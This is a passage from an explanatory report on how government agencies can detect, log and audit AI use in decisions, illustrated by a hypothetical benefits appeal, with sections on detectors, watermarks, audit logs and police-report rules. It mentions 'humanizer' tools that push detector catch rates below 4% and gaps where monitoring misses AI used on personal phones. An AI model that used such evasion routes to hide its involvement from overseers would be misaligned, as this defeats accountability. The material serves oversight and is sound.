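The Home Office rolled out the summariser after those scores were recorded, so it cannot explain them, but the units that received it already struggled to check their own work. Only 38% of senior caseworkers' reviews of technical specialists' quality assessments of decisions were satisfactory. Technical specialists also screened the summaries in the pilot, so the true error rate there could have been higher than 9%.

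### What a small sample can find

If the tool produces 1,000 summaries and 9% have serious errors, as in the pilot, 90 will have serious errors. A specialist who checks 0.3% of the summaries will read three. The chance that none of those three has a serious error is 0.91³, or about 75%, and at best the specialist will find three of the 90. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the specialist would need to read about 32 summaries.

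The Home Office's real check was more informative than this, because it covered 203 summaries. The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists read, and very little on their share of the total. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%. That is precise enough to show the tool needs work, whether they checked 0.3% or 1% of the summaries.

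Checking a sample of summaries does almost nothing for a claimant whose summary is not in it. The caseworker remains the only safeguard in nearly every case, and the Home Office has published no measure of how often caseworkers catch a bad summary.

### What would help reviewers

The evidence is strongest for links to source passages. The Los Angeles trial supports them, but it compared having an assistant that provided links against having no assistant, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the links. Worledge and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that let people verify an answer against evidence reduced over-reliance, while explanations of a model's supposed reasoning sometimes increased it.

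They cite another experiment, in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students different kinds of AI help with legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original document cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Some caseworkers in the Home Office pilot said the summaries saved them little time because they gave no source references.

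Checking links won't reveal an omitted fact, because an omitted fact has no link. The Los Angeles assistant partly avoids this problem by starting from a list of legal requirements. A similar tool for Mrs Pell's appeal would have to check whether she told the agency beforehand, and either cite page 61 or flag that it had found no evidence. The flag would at least give the officer a reason to open the call log. This approach works well for rules with clear conditions, but less well for deciding whether an asylum seeker is credible, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

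Deciding before seeing the draft deals with omissions more directly. The officer would read Mrs Pell's file and note a provisional decision before opening the AI text, so the officer would already know about the phone call. Neither Worledge and colleagues nor Hazra and colleagues tested this, and in the experiment with faces, people who had judged first still changed about a third of their answers when a biased AI disagreed. Deciding first also takes up most of the time that a summary saves. An agency could reasonably require it only for close cases and a random sample of the rest. Comparing the provisional and final decisions in that sample would also give the agency a rough measure of the AI's influence.

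An agency could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. The Home Office already has real faulty summaries, both those its specialists removed from the pilot and the 45 that failed later, and could give them to caseworkers alongside sound summaries of closed cases. If the caseworkers caught 60 of 100 faulty summaries, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, or within a slightly wider range if a few people reviewed most of the summaries. Planting errors in live cases might also keep staff alert, but that is a guess, and the agency would have to remove every planted error before issuing a decision.

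More time for review should help, because heavy workloads and deadlines make automation bias more likely. The research assistants in Los Angeles took about 14 minutes to apply the audit guidelines to a case, while the court attorneys took four. But more time is not enough by itself. The law students who worked without AI had more time than court staff and still made more mistakes than the students who used the AI assistant.

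Managers may also use the saved time for more casework. The two asylum tools together save an estimated hour per case, and if managers raised caseworkers' targets to fill that hour, none of it would be left for checking. Tuckett found that the asylum units raised their productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality targets. An agency that expects a summary to save 23 minutes could count only 13 as a saving and reserve ten for comparing the summary with the transcript.

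The person the decision concerns could check the summary too. Asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they never see the AI summary of it. Showing it to them would take time and often a translator, and some would dispute accurate summaries. But claimants know what they said, so they are unusually well placed to notice an omission. Mrs Pell would need only a minute or two with her summary to notice that her phone call was missing.

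## What the wording of a document can and cannot show

Language models use some words and phrases more often than people do, so Mrs Pell's refusal letter may contain clues that AI helped to write it. The clues in a single letter are often weak, but an agency can combine those from 10,000 letters to estimate how much of the text came from AI, without knowing which letters contain it.

### Estimating the AI share of many documents

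*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced a method that treats a large collection of texts as a mixture of human and AI writing. The method needs a sample of human text, usually from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a sample of AI text on similar subjects. To make AI versions of consumer complaints, for example, researchers had a model condense real complaints and then expand them, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

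The researchers then count how often sentences in each sample contain each word. If α is the AI share of the sentences in the collection, the expected frequency of a word is:

(1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.4% of an agency's sentences, the share of AI-written sentences, α, is 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Only about 36% of the sentences containing "pivotal" would be AI-written, so the word is weak evidence that any one of them is.

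A single word's frequency also changes with the subject, so the method uses many words at once. Let P(x) be the probability of the words in sentence x under the human frequencies, and Q(x) their probability under the AI frequencies. The researchers estimate α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the whole collection most probable. This value maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all the sentences.

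Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. They estimated that AI had generated or substantially modified 3.1% of the text in early 2023 and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. When they tested the method on blends of human and AI press releases with a known AI share, its estimates were about three percentage points too high. Correcting for that would put the 2024 figure nearer 11% and the early 2023 figure close to zero. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

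They also estimated that about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator came from AI by August 2024, so agencies evidently receive AI text as well as produce it. A decision letter that quotes a claimant's appeal could contain AI wording that no official asked for.

Newer studies examine what governments publish. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before modern chatbots, along with AI versions of them. It classified 2.1% of the written statements made to the British Parliament in the first four months of 2026 as AI-generated, compared with 0.2% in 2025. It also classified 6.5% of motions by Swedish members of parliament in the 2025–26 session as AI-generated. The researchers found no text that disclosed AI use.

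When each paragraph was checked separately, 15% of the British statements from 2026 had at least one that looked AI-written. The same check flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021. Those were almost certainly all false alarms, but the rise since then is much too large for false alarms to explain. AI seems to supply passages of official text more often than whole documents, as one would expect if officials mostly use it for incidental help.

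Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Almost none of the text looked AI-written in 2021. In 2026 the average share of AI text was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, though the true American figure could plausibly be from 1% to 11%. The share reached 10% in the US Army's journal *Military Review*, while AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI text. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose study Pangram helped to fund, recommend reporting trends across many documents rather than making confident claims about single ones.

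Estimates of AI text on government websites depend heavily on whether they correct for a detector's mistakes. Pew Research Center (2026) ran an open version of the Pangram detector on English-language pages and flagged 0.76% of those on .gov addresses in the first half of 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same web archive but corrected for both false alarms and missed AI text. It estimated that 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. Its figures imply a .gov share of 1.8% in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the correction probably leaves some false alarms in. Both studies also count old pages that are still online, so the share among newly written pages is hard to infer.

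None of these estimates covers letters like Mrs Pell's, because agencies don't publish such letters. An agency could apply the mixture method to its own letters, using those from before 2022 as the human sample, without accusing any individual of using AI. It would need to remove the standard paragraphs first. Otherwise, a single template rewritten with Copilot in 2024 would make thousands of letters look AI-assisted.

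### How detectors judge a single document

An AI-text detector estimates from wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. In studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite, readers who tried to do the same typically did little better than chance, so the senior officer probably wouldn't notice that a draft came from Copilot.

Some detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others compare the probabilities that different models give to the same words. Still others, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors of these kinds on human academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The four that relied on simple predictability flagged nearly all of the manuscripts as AI.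 Official letters may be misjudged in the same way, because they are full of predictable phrases such as "I am writing to inform you".

The best commercial detectors are much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that an institution set a policy cap in advance, meaning the highest rate of false alarms it will tolerate. Only Pangram met a strict cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly every passage that an AI had written from a short prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of passages in which the AI had imitated a particular author from five samples.

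General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written each document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the result agrees with the other tests.

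Several models could also identify which company's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it almost never identified the exact version of a recent model. This might help an agency spot shadow AI. If its approved assistant used only OpenAI's models and a letter read like Claude's writing, the caseworker may have used another tool. But the test texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which leave far more room for a model's style than a benefit letter does.

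### Edited drafts, short letters and non-native writers

Officials often use AI to improve text they have written themselves, and detectors are less consistent on such text. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, the best models in the study by Desai and colleagues detected the AI's involvement in 77% to 81% of documents. Some of the misses are understandable, since one set of test documents included edits that typically changed only 2% of the words.

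Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Google model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15, so these flags mostly reflect real AI editing. But a flag doesn't show whether a caseworker had Copilot tidy her own reasoning or write the reasoning for her.

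The researchers also ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The two detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them. Few officials have reason to use such a program now. If an agency began to discipline people because of detector results, those with the most to hide could easily avoid detection by using one, while colleagues who had only asked for a grammar check would still risk being flagged.

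Some detectors label text "mixed" if it seems part human and part AI, which is often accurate for an AI-assisted letter. However, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI", but made many more mistakes when "mixed" also counted as AI use. An agency looking for incidental assistance would therefore have to rely on the less reliable label.

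Many detectors also have a recommended minimum length, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that the company Turnitin suggests 300 words. Without the standard paragraphs, the part of Mrs Pell's letter that is about her might be 80 words long.

Early detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI. Turnitin found that its own detector had a higher false-alarm rate for these writers only on texts below the 300-word minimum. The makers of Pangram have also worked on the problem, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the version released in May 2026 raises fewer false alarms on non-native writing. But when Park and colleagues tested open detectors, using only manuscripts by non-native speakers, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. After human editors improved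 the English, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8% and another's rose from 25% to 32%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts, though the company doesn't obviously gain from the result. An agency that picked a free detector without testing it could wrongly suspect many of its staff who are non-native speakers.

### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged letter contains AI text depends on how common AI-drafted letters are, as well as on the detector. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 letters with a detector that catches 90% of AI-drafted letters and wrongly flags 2% of human ones.

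If AI drafted 20% of the letters, the detector correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI letters and wrongly flags 160 of the 8,000 human ones, so about 92% of its flags are right. If AI drafted only 2%, it correctly flags 180 of 200 and wrongly flags 196 of 9,800, so only 48% of its flags are right. A flagged letter is then slightly more likely to have been written by the official than by AI, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

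The same detector can still give a good estimate of the agency's overall share of AI letters, using the same correction as for surveys in which some people wrongly say yes. The agency subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of letters flagged, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example with few AI letters, the detector flags 376 of 10,000, or 3.76%. The estimate is (3.76% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 2%, which is correct even though more than half of the individual flags are wrong.

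The best detectors now have false alarm rates well below 2%. At Gemini's rate of one false alarm in 10,000, about 99% of the flags would be right even if AI drafted only 2% of the letters. False alarms would then matter less than missed AI text. But that rate comes from essays, news, fiction and similar writing, and official letters may differ. Epoch AI found no false alarms among 495 passages for two detectors, but with a test that small, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, at which only three-quarters of the flags would be right. An agency can measure the rate for its own letters by running the detector on a few thousand from before ChatGPT, because every flag there would be a mistake.

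Some institutions already act on detector results. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used the detector Pangram to check submissions to its 2026 position paper track, after testing it for false positives. It decided to reject 178 submissions, 18% of the total, and to ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. An agency would do better to ask for evidence, because that treats the flag as a reason to look further. But a caseworker could provide evidence only if she had earlier drafts, notes or a record of what she had asked the AI to do.

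### Watermarks and content credentials

An AI company can make its text easier to recognise by adding a statistical watermark. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before the model picks each word, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely to be picked. The division changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Somebody with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves, which would be about 50% in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

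If 130 words in a 200-word passage come from the favoured halves, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 50,000. For 39 words in a 60-word passage, which is the same proportion, it is more than 1 in 100. A watermark that is convincing in a long report may therefore be weak evidence in the few sentences that concern Mrs Pell.

Because the watermark is in the choice of words, it survives when the caseworker copies a paragraph from a chatbot into Word. It weakens as she replaces words or mixes the paragraph with her own writing, and it may disappear if she has another AI rewrite the text. Suvanto and colleagues point out that it also works only if the company that runs the model has added it. A letter without a watermark could come from a person or from a model that doesn't use one.

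Unlike a watermark, a content credential is stored beside the text. It is a signed record attached to a file, and it can include what software produced the contents and when. The software computes a short code from the contents and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the code, which won't match if even one word has changed. This can be much stronger evidence than a watermark, and it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

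But the credential is attached to the file, so if the caseworker copies three sentences from an AI-generated summary into a letter, the credential isn't copied with them. To preserve the link to the summary, the word processor would have to record where the pasted text came from and add that to the letter's provenance record. Printing the letter or pasting its text into an email would lose that record again. A valid credential can therefore show where a file came from, but readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

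### Accidental traces

Officials sometimes leave clearer evidence by mistake. A letter to Mrs Pell might end with an offer to make the tone warmer because the caseworker copied the chatbot's closing remark along with the draft, and a reader would recognise this without a detector. Invented facts and citations can be nearly as revealing. A British police force cited a football match that had never taken place, and its chief constable later confirmed that the error came from Copilot.

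In that case the confirmation mattered as much as the error, because people also cite the wrong document, copy details from another case or misremember a name. A mistake like that could explain the wrong job duties in the Canadian refusal letter. An odd fact in a document is a good reason to ask how it got there, but the answer usually has to come from evidence outside the document.

Accidental traces also give a distorted picture of how officials use AI. They turn up where staff check least, because careful officials remove them before signing. As hallucinations become rarer, there will be fewer traces to find even if AI use keeps growing, so an agency that counted only letters containing them could wrongly conclude that AI use was declining.

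### Wording and the decision itself

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI-generated wording was carried over into the document. It would flag a letter that Copilot drafted after an officer had made the decision, but not one that a caseworker wrote herself after relying on a faulty AI summary.

The study by Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify if the ideas in a text came from a person or an AI. One group of test texts was stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. On official letters, this method might reveal some assistance that left no AI wording behind. It may not work as well there, though, because the rule and the file determine most of what a benefit decision contains, whereas a story's plot could be almost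 anything. An omission would be harder still to detect, since the AI's contribution would be that the letter doesn't mention a phone call. Even if a model could detect that the AI had first suggested refusing Mrs Pell, the officer might have refused her without the suggestion.

Detector results can help show whether AI influenced decisions if researchers also have the outcomes and a suitable comparison. Latona and colleagues had both for peer review, where they could compare the scores that flagged and unflagged reviewers gave the same papers. Benefit appeals usually have one caseworker and one signatory each, so the same comparison usually isn't possible. If an agency found more refusals among flagged letters, AI might have caused them, or caseworkers might prefer to have help when writing with bad news.

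## What office software records, and what it leaves out

Suppose Mrs Pell's caseworker opens the ninety-page file in Word, asks Copilot for a summary, copies three sentences from it into the refusal letter, and passes the letter to the senior officer to sign. The agency's software keeps some trace of nearly every step, but the traces are stored in different places for different periods, and the most useful ones are filed under the caseworker's name rather than the case number.

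### From the request to the signed letter

When Copilot answers, the software adds an entry to the agency's audit log. According to Microsoft, the entry records the user, the time, the program, and the files and emails that Copilot opened to produce the answer. It also has fields for the model's name and version, and shows whether Copilot searched the web. For Mrs Pell's appeal, the entry might show that the caseworker used Copilot in Word at 10:14 on 3 June, and that Copilot read a file called "Pell appeal bundle".

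The entry has an identifying number for each prompt and reply, but not their text, which is stored in a hidden folder in the caseworker's mailbox. David Robbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that an agency has to use eDiscovery, a search tool for legal disclosure and investigations, to read the text. A keyword search returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so a search for "Pell" could find the caseworker's request but miss a reply that refers to Pell only as "the claimant". The investigator can include such replies by choosing an option that adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each matching message.

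According to Microsoft, an organisation can keep prompts and replies or delete them. If it keeps them for 30 days and then deletes them, a chat that the caseworker deletes on the tenth day stays searchable until shortly after the thirtieth. If its policy is only to delete, Microsoft indicates that the same chat will typically be permanently deleted within about eight days of her deleting it. A legal hold on her mailbox prevents this if somebody imposes it in time.

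Audit log entries last 180 days by default. With that setting, if an agency discovered in June that its assistant had been dropping call-log entries since March, it could probably still work out from the file names in the audit log which appeals staff had summarised with Copilot. By November, the audit log entries for March and April would be gone.

The common fields in a Copilot entry don't record what the user does with the answer. When the caseworker pastes the three sentences into the letter, SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, logs that she modified the file but not what she changed. Version history, which keeps earlier copies of a document, fills some of this gap. By default, it keeps up to 500 versions with no expiry date, according to Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts*. An investigator could compare two versions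 and find a new paragraph, but couldn't tell whether the caseworker typed it, pasted it from Copilot or took it from a colleague's email.

An agency can also choose an automatic setting that thins out older versions. Microsoft's *Plan version storage on document libraries (Preview)* estimates that this uses 96% less storage over six months than keeping 500 versions. The deletions are permanent and bypass the recycle bin, though a retention policy or legal hold overrides them, according to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*. A reviewer looking for several versions saved within one hour in June might find only one left.

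The evidence can be better when Copilot edits the letter itself. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes if Track Changes is on. In June 2026, Microsoft began a general rollout of an update that lets users turn on tracking from Copilot and makes the changes visible by default (Microsoft, 2026). But somebody has to accept the changes before the letter goes to Mrs Pell, and accepting them removes the marks.

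Copilot Pages, a separate tool for shared documents, keeps the labels in place. According to Microsoft, it marks text as Copilot's and shows who prompted it and when. This is close to a provenance record, but an agency would benefit only if it drafted its letters in Pages. Pages are also stored outside the mailbox, so a legal hold on the caseworker's mailbox does not preserve them. Microsoft indicates that its other labels for AI content apply to images, video and audio.

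Google Workspace, the main rival to Microsoft's office software, keeps similar logs. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, program, time and device, but none for the text of prompts or replies. One field shows whether the user asked for a summary or for new text. Microsoft's common fields don't show this, so an investigator would have to read the prompt to find out.

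Google added much of this logging one product at a time. Since 2024, the Google Drive log has recorded each file that Google's assistant, Gemini, reads to answer a request (Google, 2024). Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced similar entries for emails. Google did not begin rolling out audit logs for Gemini Notebook, where users collect sources and ask questions about them, until September 2026 (Google, 2026). Even established logs can have gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reports that some Copilot entries used to omit the files Copilot had read, a fault Microsoft has since fixed.

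### Editing, reading and personal accounts

To find out whether Copilot's wording survived into the signed letter, somebody has to compare the stored reply with the letter. A simple way is to break both texts into overlapping runs of five words. If R is the set of runs in the reply and L the set in the letter, the share of the letter that matches the reply is:

(number of runs in both R and L) ÷ (number of runs in L)

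Mrs Pell's letter has about 80 words without its standard paragraphs, which makes 76 five-word runs. If 38 of them also appear in the reply, the match is 50%. The agency should first remove any runs that also appear in the case file, because Copilot and the caseworker might both have quoted the same rule. Changing a single word breaks up to five runs, so even light editing lowers the match quickly. Still, the comparison is much stronger evidence than an AI-text detector's estimate, because it uses what Copilot wrote.

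Copilot's stored reply can also help when none of its words reached the letter. If the caseworker read a summary and deleted it, a reviewer who found the stored copy in the caseworker's mailbox could see that it left out the phone call. This would make it more plausible that the summary influenced her decision, though she might have skipped the call log anyway.

It is harder to establish whether the senior officer read the evidence. SharePoint logs when a user opens or previews a file, but Microsoft warns that the type of entry is no guarantee of what the user intended, and that a browser can create a preview entry by fetching content in advance. The entries also cover whole files, so if the appeal bundle is one PDF, the log may look the same whether the officer stopped at the first page or reached page 61.

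A missing entry is more informative. If the log doesn't show that the officer opened the bundle before signing, she probably relied on the summary, unless a colleague had emailed or printed her a copy. An agency that stored the call log and the hospital letter as separate files would at least know which documents nobody had opened.

Microsoft's audit log can record some use of shadow AI, because it can cover other companies' tools, but an agency has to turn this on and pay by the number of entries. To keep a record of what staff type into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, the agency also needs a policy that captures the content. Neither measure is likely to record what happens on a phone the agency doesn't manage. The caseworker could photograph part of the file, have a chatbot on her phone summarise it, and type the result into Word. The agency's logs would show only that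 she had edited a letter.

### Draft One and California's rule for police reports

California's rule on recording AI drafts of police reports is one of the most developed. Much of the argument there has been about Draft One, a tool from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The officer chooses a body-camera recording, states the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge, and can speak or type extra details. Draft One then writes a narrative from the transcript, with bracketed placeholders where information is missing. The officer edits the narrative, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's system.

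A 2025 investigation by the digital rights group EFF found that Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. An Axon product manager said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. The audit log recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what Draft One wrote. If a report contained a false claim, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the software had introduced it.

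Some departments could not list the reports written with Draft One's help. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in every such report, so it could search for the words "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The disclosure was therefore more useful than the audit log for finding these reports.

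Axon's director of strategic relationships defended the design by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replies that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas Draft One adds a second source. EFF's argument is better because an officer who leaves Draft One's sentence unchanged may be adopting a claim they never remembered, rather than revising their own memory of the incident.

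Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with AI. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on these reports, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy, according to EFF. California's SB 524, which the state's public defenders sponsored, requires more. *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, lists the California law's requirements. Each page of the report must disclose the use of AI, and the report must name every AI program used. The author must sign to confirm that they verified the contents. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

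The California Legislature's text of an early version of the bill would have required departments to keep every draft. The final version covers only the first, which California's *Penal Code section 13663* defines as the initial document or narrative that AI alone produced. This saves storage but can miss later AI wording, because Draft One lets an officer add details and generate the narrative again. For example, the first draft might say that a man raised his hand, and the third that he made a threatening gesture. If the officer submits the third and the department keeps only the first, "threatening gesture" will look like the officer's own wording. It would be safer to also keep the draft that the officer started editing.

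When California passed the law, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change Draft One or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon seems to have changed it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026) includes a report on the retention of original AI-generated drafts. But the guide still says the details officers speak or type are not stored, although the audit trail shows whether they gave any. A reviewer with the original draft may therefore be unable to tell whether a claim came from the officer's spoken notes or from the model.

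Departments can also set Draft One to insert obvious errors, which officers must remove before they submit a report, or to require a minimum amount of editing. These settings should catch an officer who reads nothing, but an officer could satisfy both by deleting an absurd sentence and rewording a few others, and still miss a plausible mistake. Officers can also copy the text in pieces of up to 250 characters, and Draft One doesn't ask them to sign the statement until they have copied half of it.

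### A provenance record for Mrs Pell's appeal

A benefits agency could adapt the California rule, but it would need to record more than the first draft and the user's name. Police officers usually write about events they attended, whereas Mrs Pell's caseworker knows about the phone call only from the file. So the record has to show what evidence the AI received and what the signatory relied on. The version below assumes that the caseworker noticed the missing call and corrected the summary.

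| Field | Entry for Mrs Pell's appeal | Who or what fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Copilot in Word, with the model's name and version | Software |
| Task | Summarise the file for the senior officer | Software can copy the prompt; the caseworker clarifies it if necessary |
| Sources supplied | Appeal bundle, 90 pages; hearing transcript | Software lists the files; the caseworker adds anything pasted or typed |
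| Output kept | The summary as Copilot wrote it | Software |
| Edits | Added the call on page 61 | Software compares the versions; the caseworker explains important changes |
| Reviewer | The senior officer, who checked pages 12 and 61 | Software gives the name; the officer states what she checked |
| Reasons adopted | In hospital (page 12); rang the day before (page 61); appeal allowed | The officer |

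The agency should keep this record in the case file. A reviewer could then find it without knowing which caseworker's mailbox to search or hoping that the prompt mentioned Mrs Pell by name. The record should also include a question about whether any other AI tool contributed, because software can't fill in the other fields for a chatbot on somebody's phone. Some staff will answer falsely, but others may not have realised until then that such use mattered.

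The field for reasons is the most important, and software shouldn't fill it in. Copilot could easily produce a convincing explanation for a decision, even one the officer had made for other reasons. If the officer writes two or three sentences with page numbers, a reviewer can compare them with the evidence. The page numbers may also prevent some mistakes. To refuse the appeal because Mrs Pell gave no notice, the officer would have to cite the call log and confirm that it shows no call, and she would probably find the line on page 61. Nobody seems to have tested this, so an agency should measure whether it works before relying on it.

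Even a complete record of the AI's contributions would not show whether they changed the decision, so it would still be useful to record provisional decisions in a sample of cases.

Hopkins suggests that an agency start with one drafting task and map its record from the source to the final approval. He also thinks that senior leaders, not individual staff, should decide which records AI may help to write and what the organisation must keep. A caseworker who runs a grammar check on a paragraph shouldn't have to decide whether to record the check.

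### Costs and objections

If the fields that a person must fill in take three minutes per appeal, 10,000 appeals will take 500 hours, or roughly a third of one full-time employee's year. Three minutes is far less than the estimated 23 minutes per case that the Home Office's asylum summaries saved. The staff time required would rise quickly if the agency also required the record for routine emails.

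Staff may object to surveillance. According to Microsoft, administrators with the right permissions and policies in place can already see prompts, replies and users' names in its security tools. A manager who looked through these could learn that a caseworker had asked Copilot to explain a rule she was supposed to know. A provenance record adds little to this surveillance, because it covers only work that fed into a consequential decision. The agency could keep everything else for a shorter time and promise not to use prompts in performance reviews. It could also audit investigators' activity, since Microsoft's audit log includes eDiscovery searches and the terms used. Some staff still won't believe the promise and will use AI on their phones instead, which is a good reason to keep the record narrow.

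Logging also creates more copies of private information. Mrs Pell's medical details might appear in the case file, the prompt, the reply and any export that an investigator makes. Copilot can also save details as "memories" to personalise later answers. According to Robbins, retention policies don't apply to these memories, and deleting a conversation doesn't delete any memory saved from it. Google stores Gemini Notebook data globally and doesn't let customers confine it to a region. An agency can limit the problem by listing source documents in the record instead of copying them, and by deleting the mailbox copy once the summary is in the case file. It may also want to turn off features whose data it can't control.

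The text itself takes up very little storage. A two-page summary contains about 5,000 characters, so plain-text copies for 10,000 appeals would take up about 50 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Complete version histories of formatted documents take much more space, but for most purposes the agency needs only the AI output, the version that went to the signatory and the final letter.

The fear of litigation is harder to dismiss, because a good record will sometimes cause an agency to lose a case. If Copilot's draft accused Mrs Pell of lying and the caseworker deleted the accusation, Mrs Pell's lawyer might still use the draft to suggest that the agency was biased. California addresses a similar worry with a rule that an AI draft is not an officer's official statement. A similar rule for benefits decisions would let the agency disown a deleted sentence, but the lawyer could still ask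 where a sentence that was kept came from. A draft can also protect an official, for example by showing that she corrected the error she is accused of making. An agency that keeps no drafts in its case files may still have to disclose the copies in its mailboxes.

Kate Chatfield, who heads the public defenders' association behind SB 524, argues for disclosure in a California Senate press release, saying that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. An official summary can have the same effect on a benefit claim. If the record shows that the agency refused Mrs Pell because of a missing line, the agency loses the case because its decision was wrong.

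Officers could also start entering the same stock sentence in every file. Automatic fields reduce this risk by leaving them less to write, but can't make them think about their reasons. The agency could check 50 completed records a month, comparing the stated reasons with the pages they cite. If many page numbers were wrong or the same reasons kept appearing in unrelated cases, it would know that officers were not using the record properly. Even then, it could use the saved AI summaries to find the other appeals in which Copilot had left out a phone call.

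## What three inquiries could reconstruct afterwards

Few agencies keep anything like the provenance record suggested for Mrs Pell's appeal, so investigators who later ask what AI contributed to a decision must rely on whatever emails, drafts and memories survive. That happened with a British police force's advice to keep visiting football fans out of a match, an Australian panel that speeds up housing projects, and a Welsh review that preceded the closure of a public body. In all three cases it became clear that officials had used AI, but nobody properly tested whether it had changed the decision.

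### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group, which advises on large events, had to consider whether away fans should attend, and it relied heavily on West Midlands Police. The force first planned to accommodate the visitors. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the force changed its position after talking to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier and reading official Dutch reports. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the case for the home secretary. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) presents its findings.

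The two accounts together give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What the force gave the group | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing on the risks | One, about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam |
| 10 October | Letter giving reasons to exclude away fans | Several claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Spoken briefing, after which the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets | None of the letter's errors repeated |
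| 24 October | Written report, for a fresh look at the advice | The letter's errors and further ones, including an invented match |

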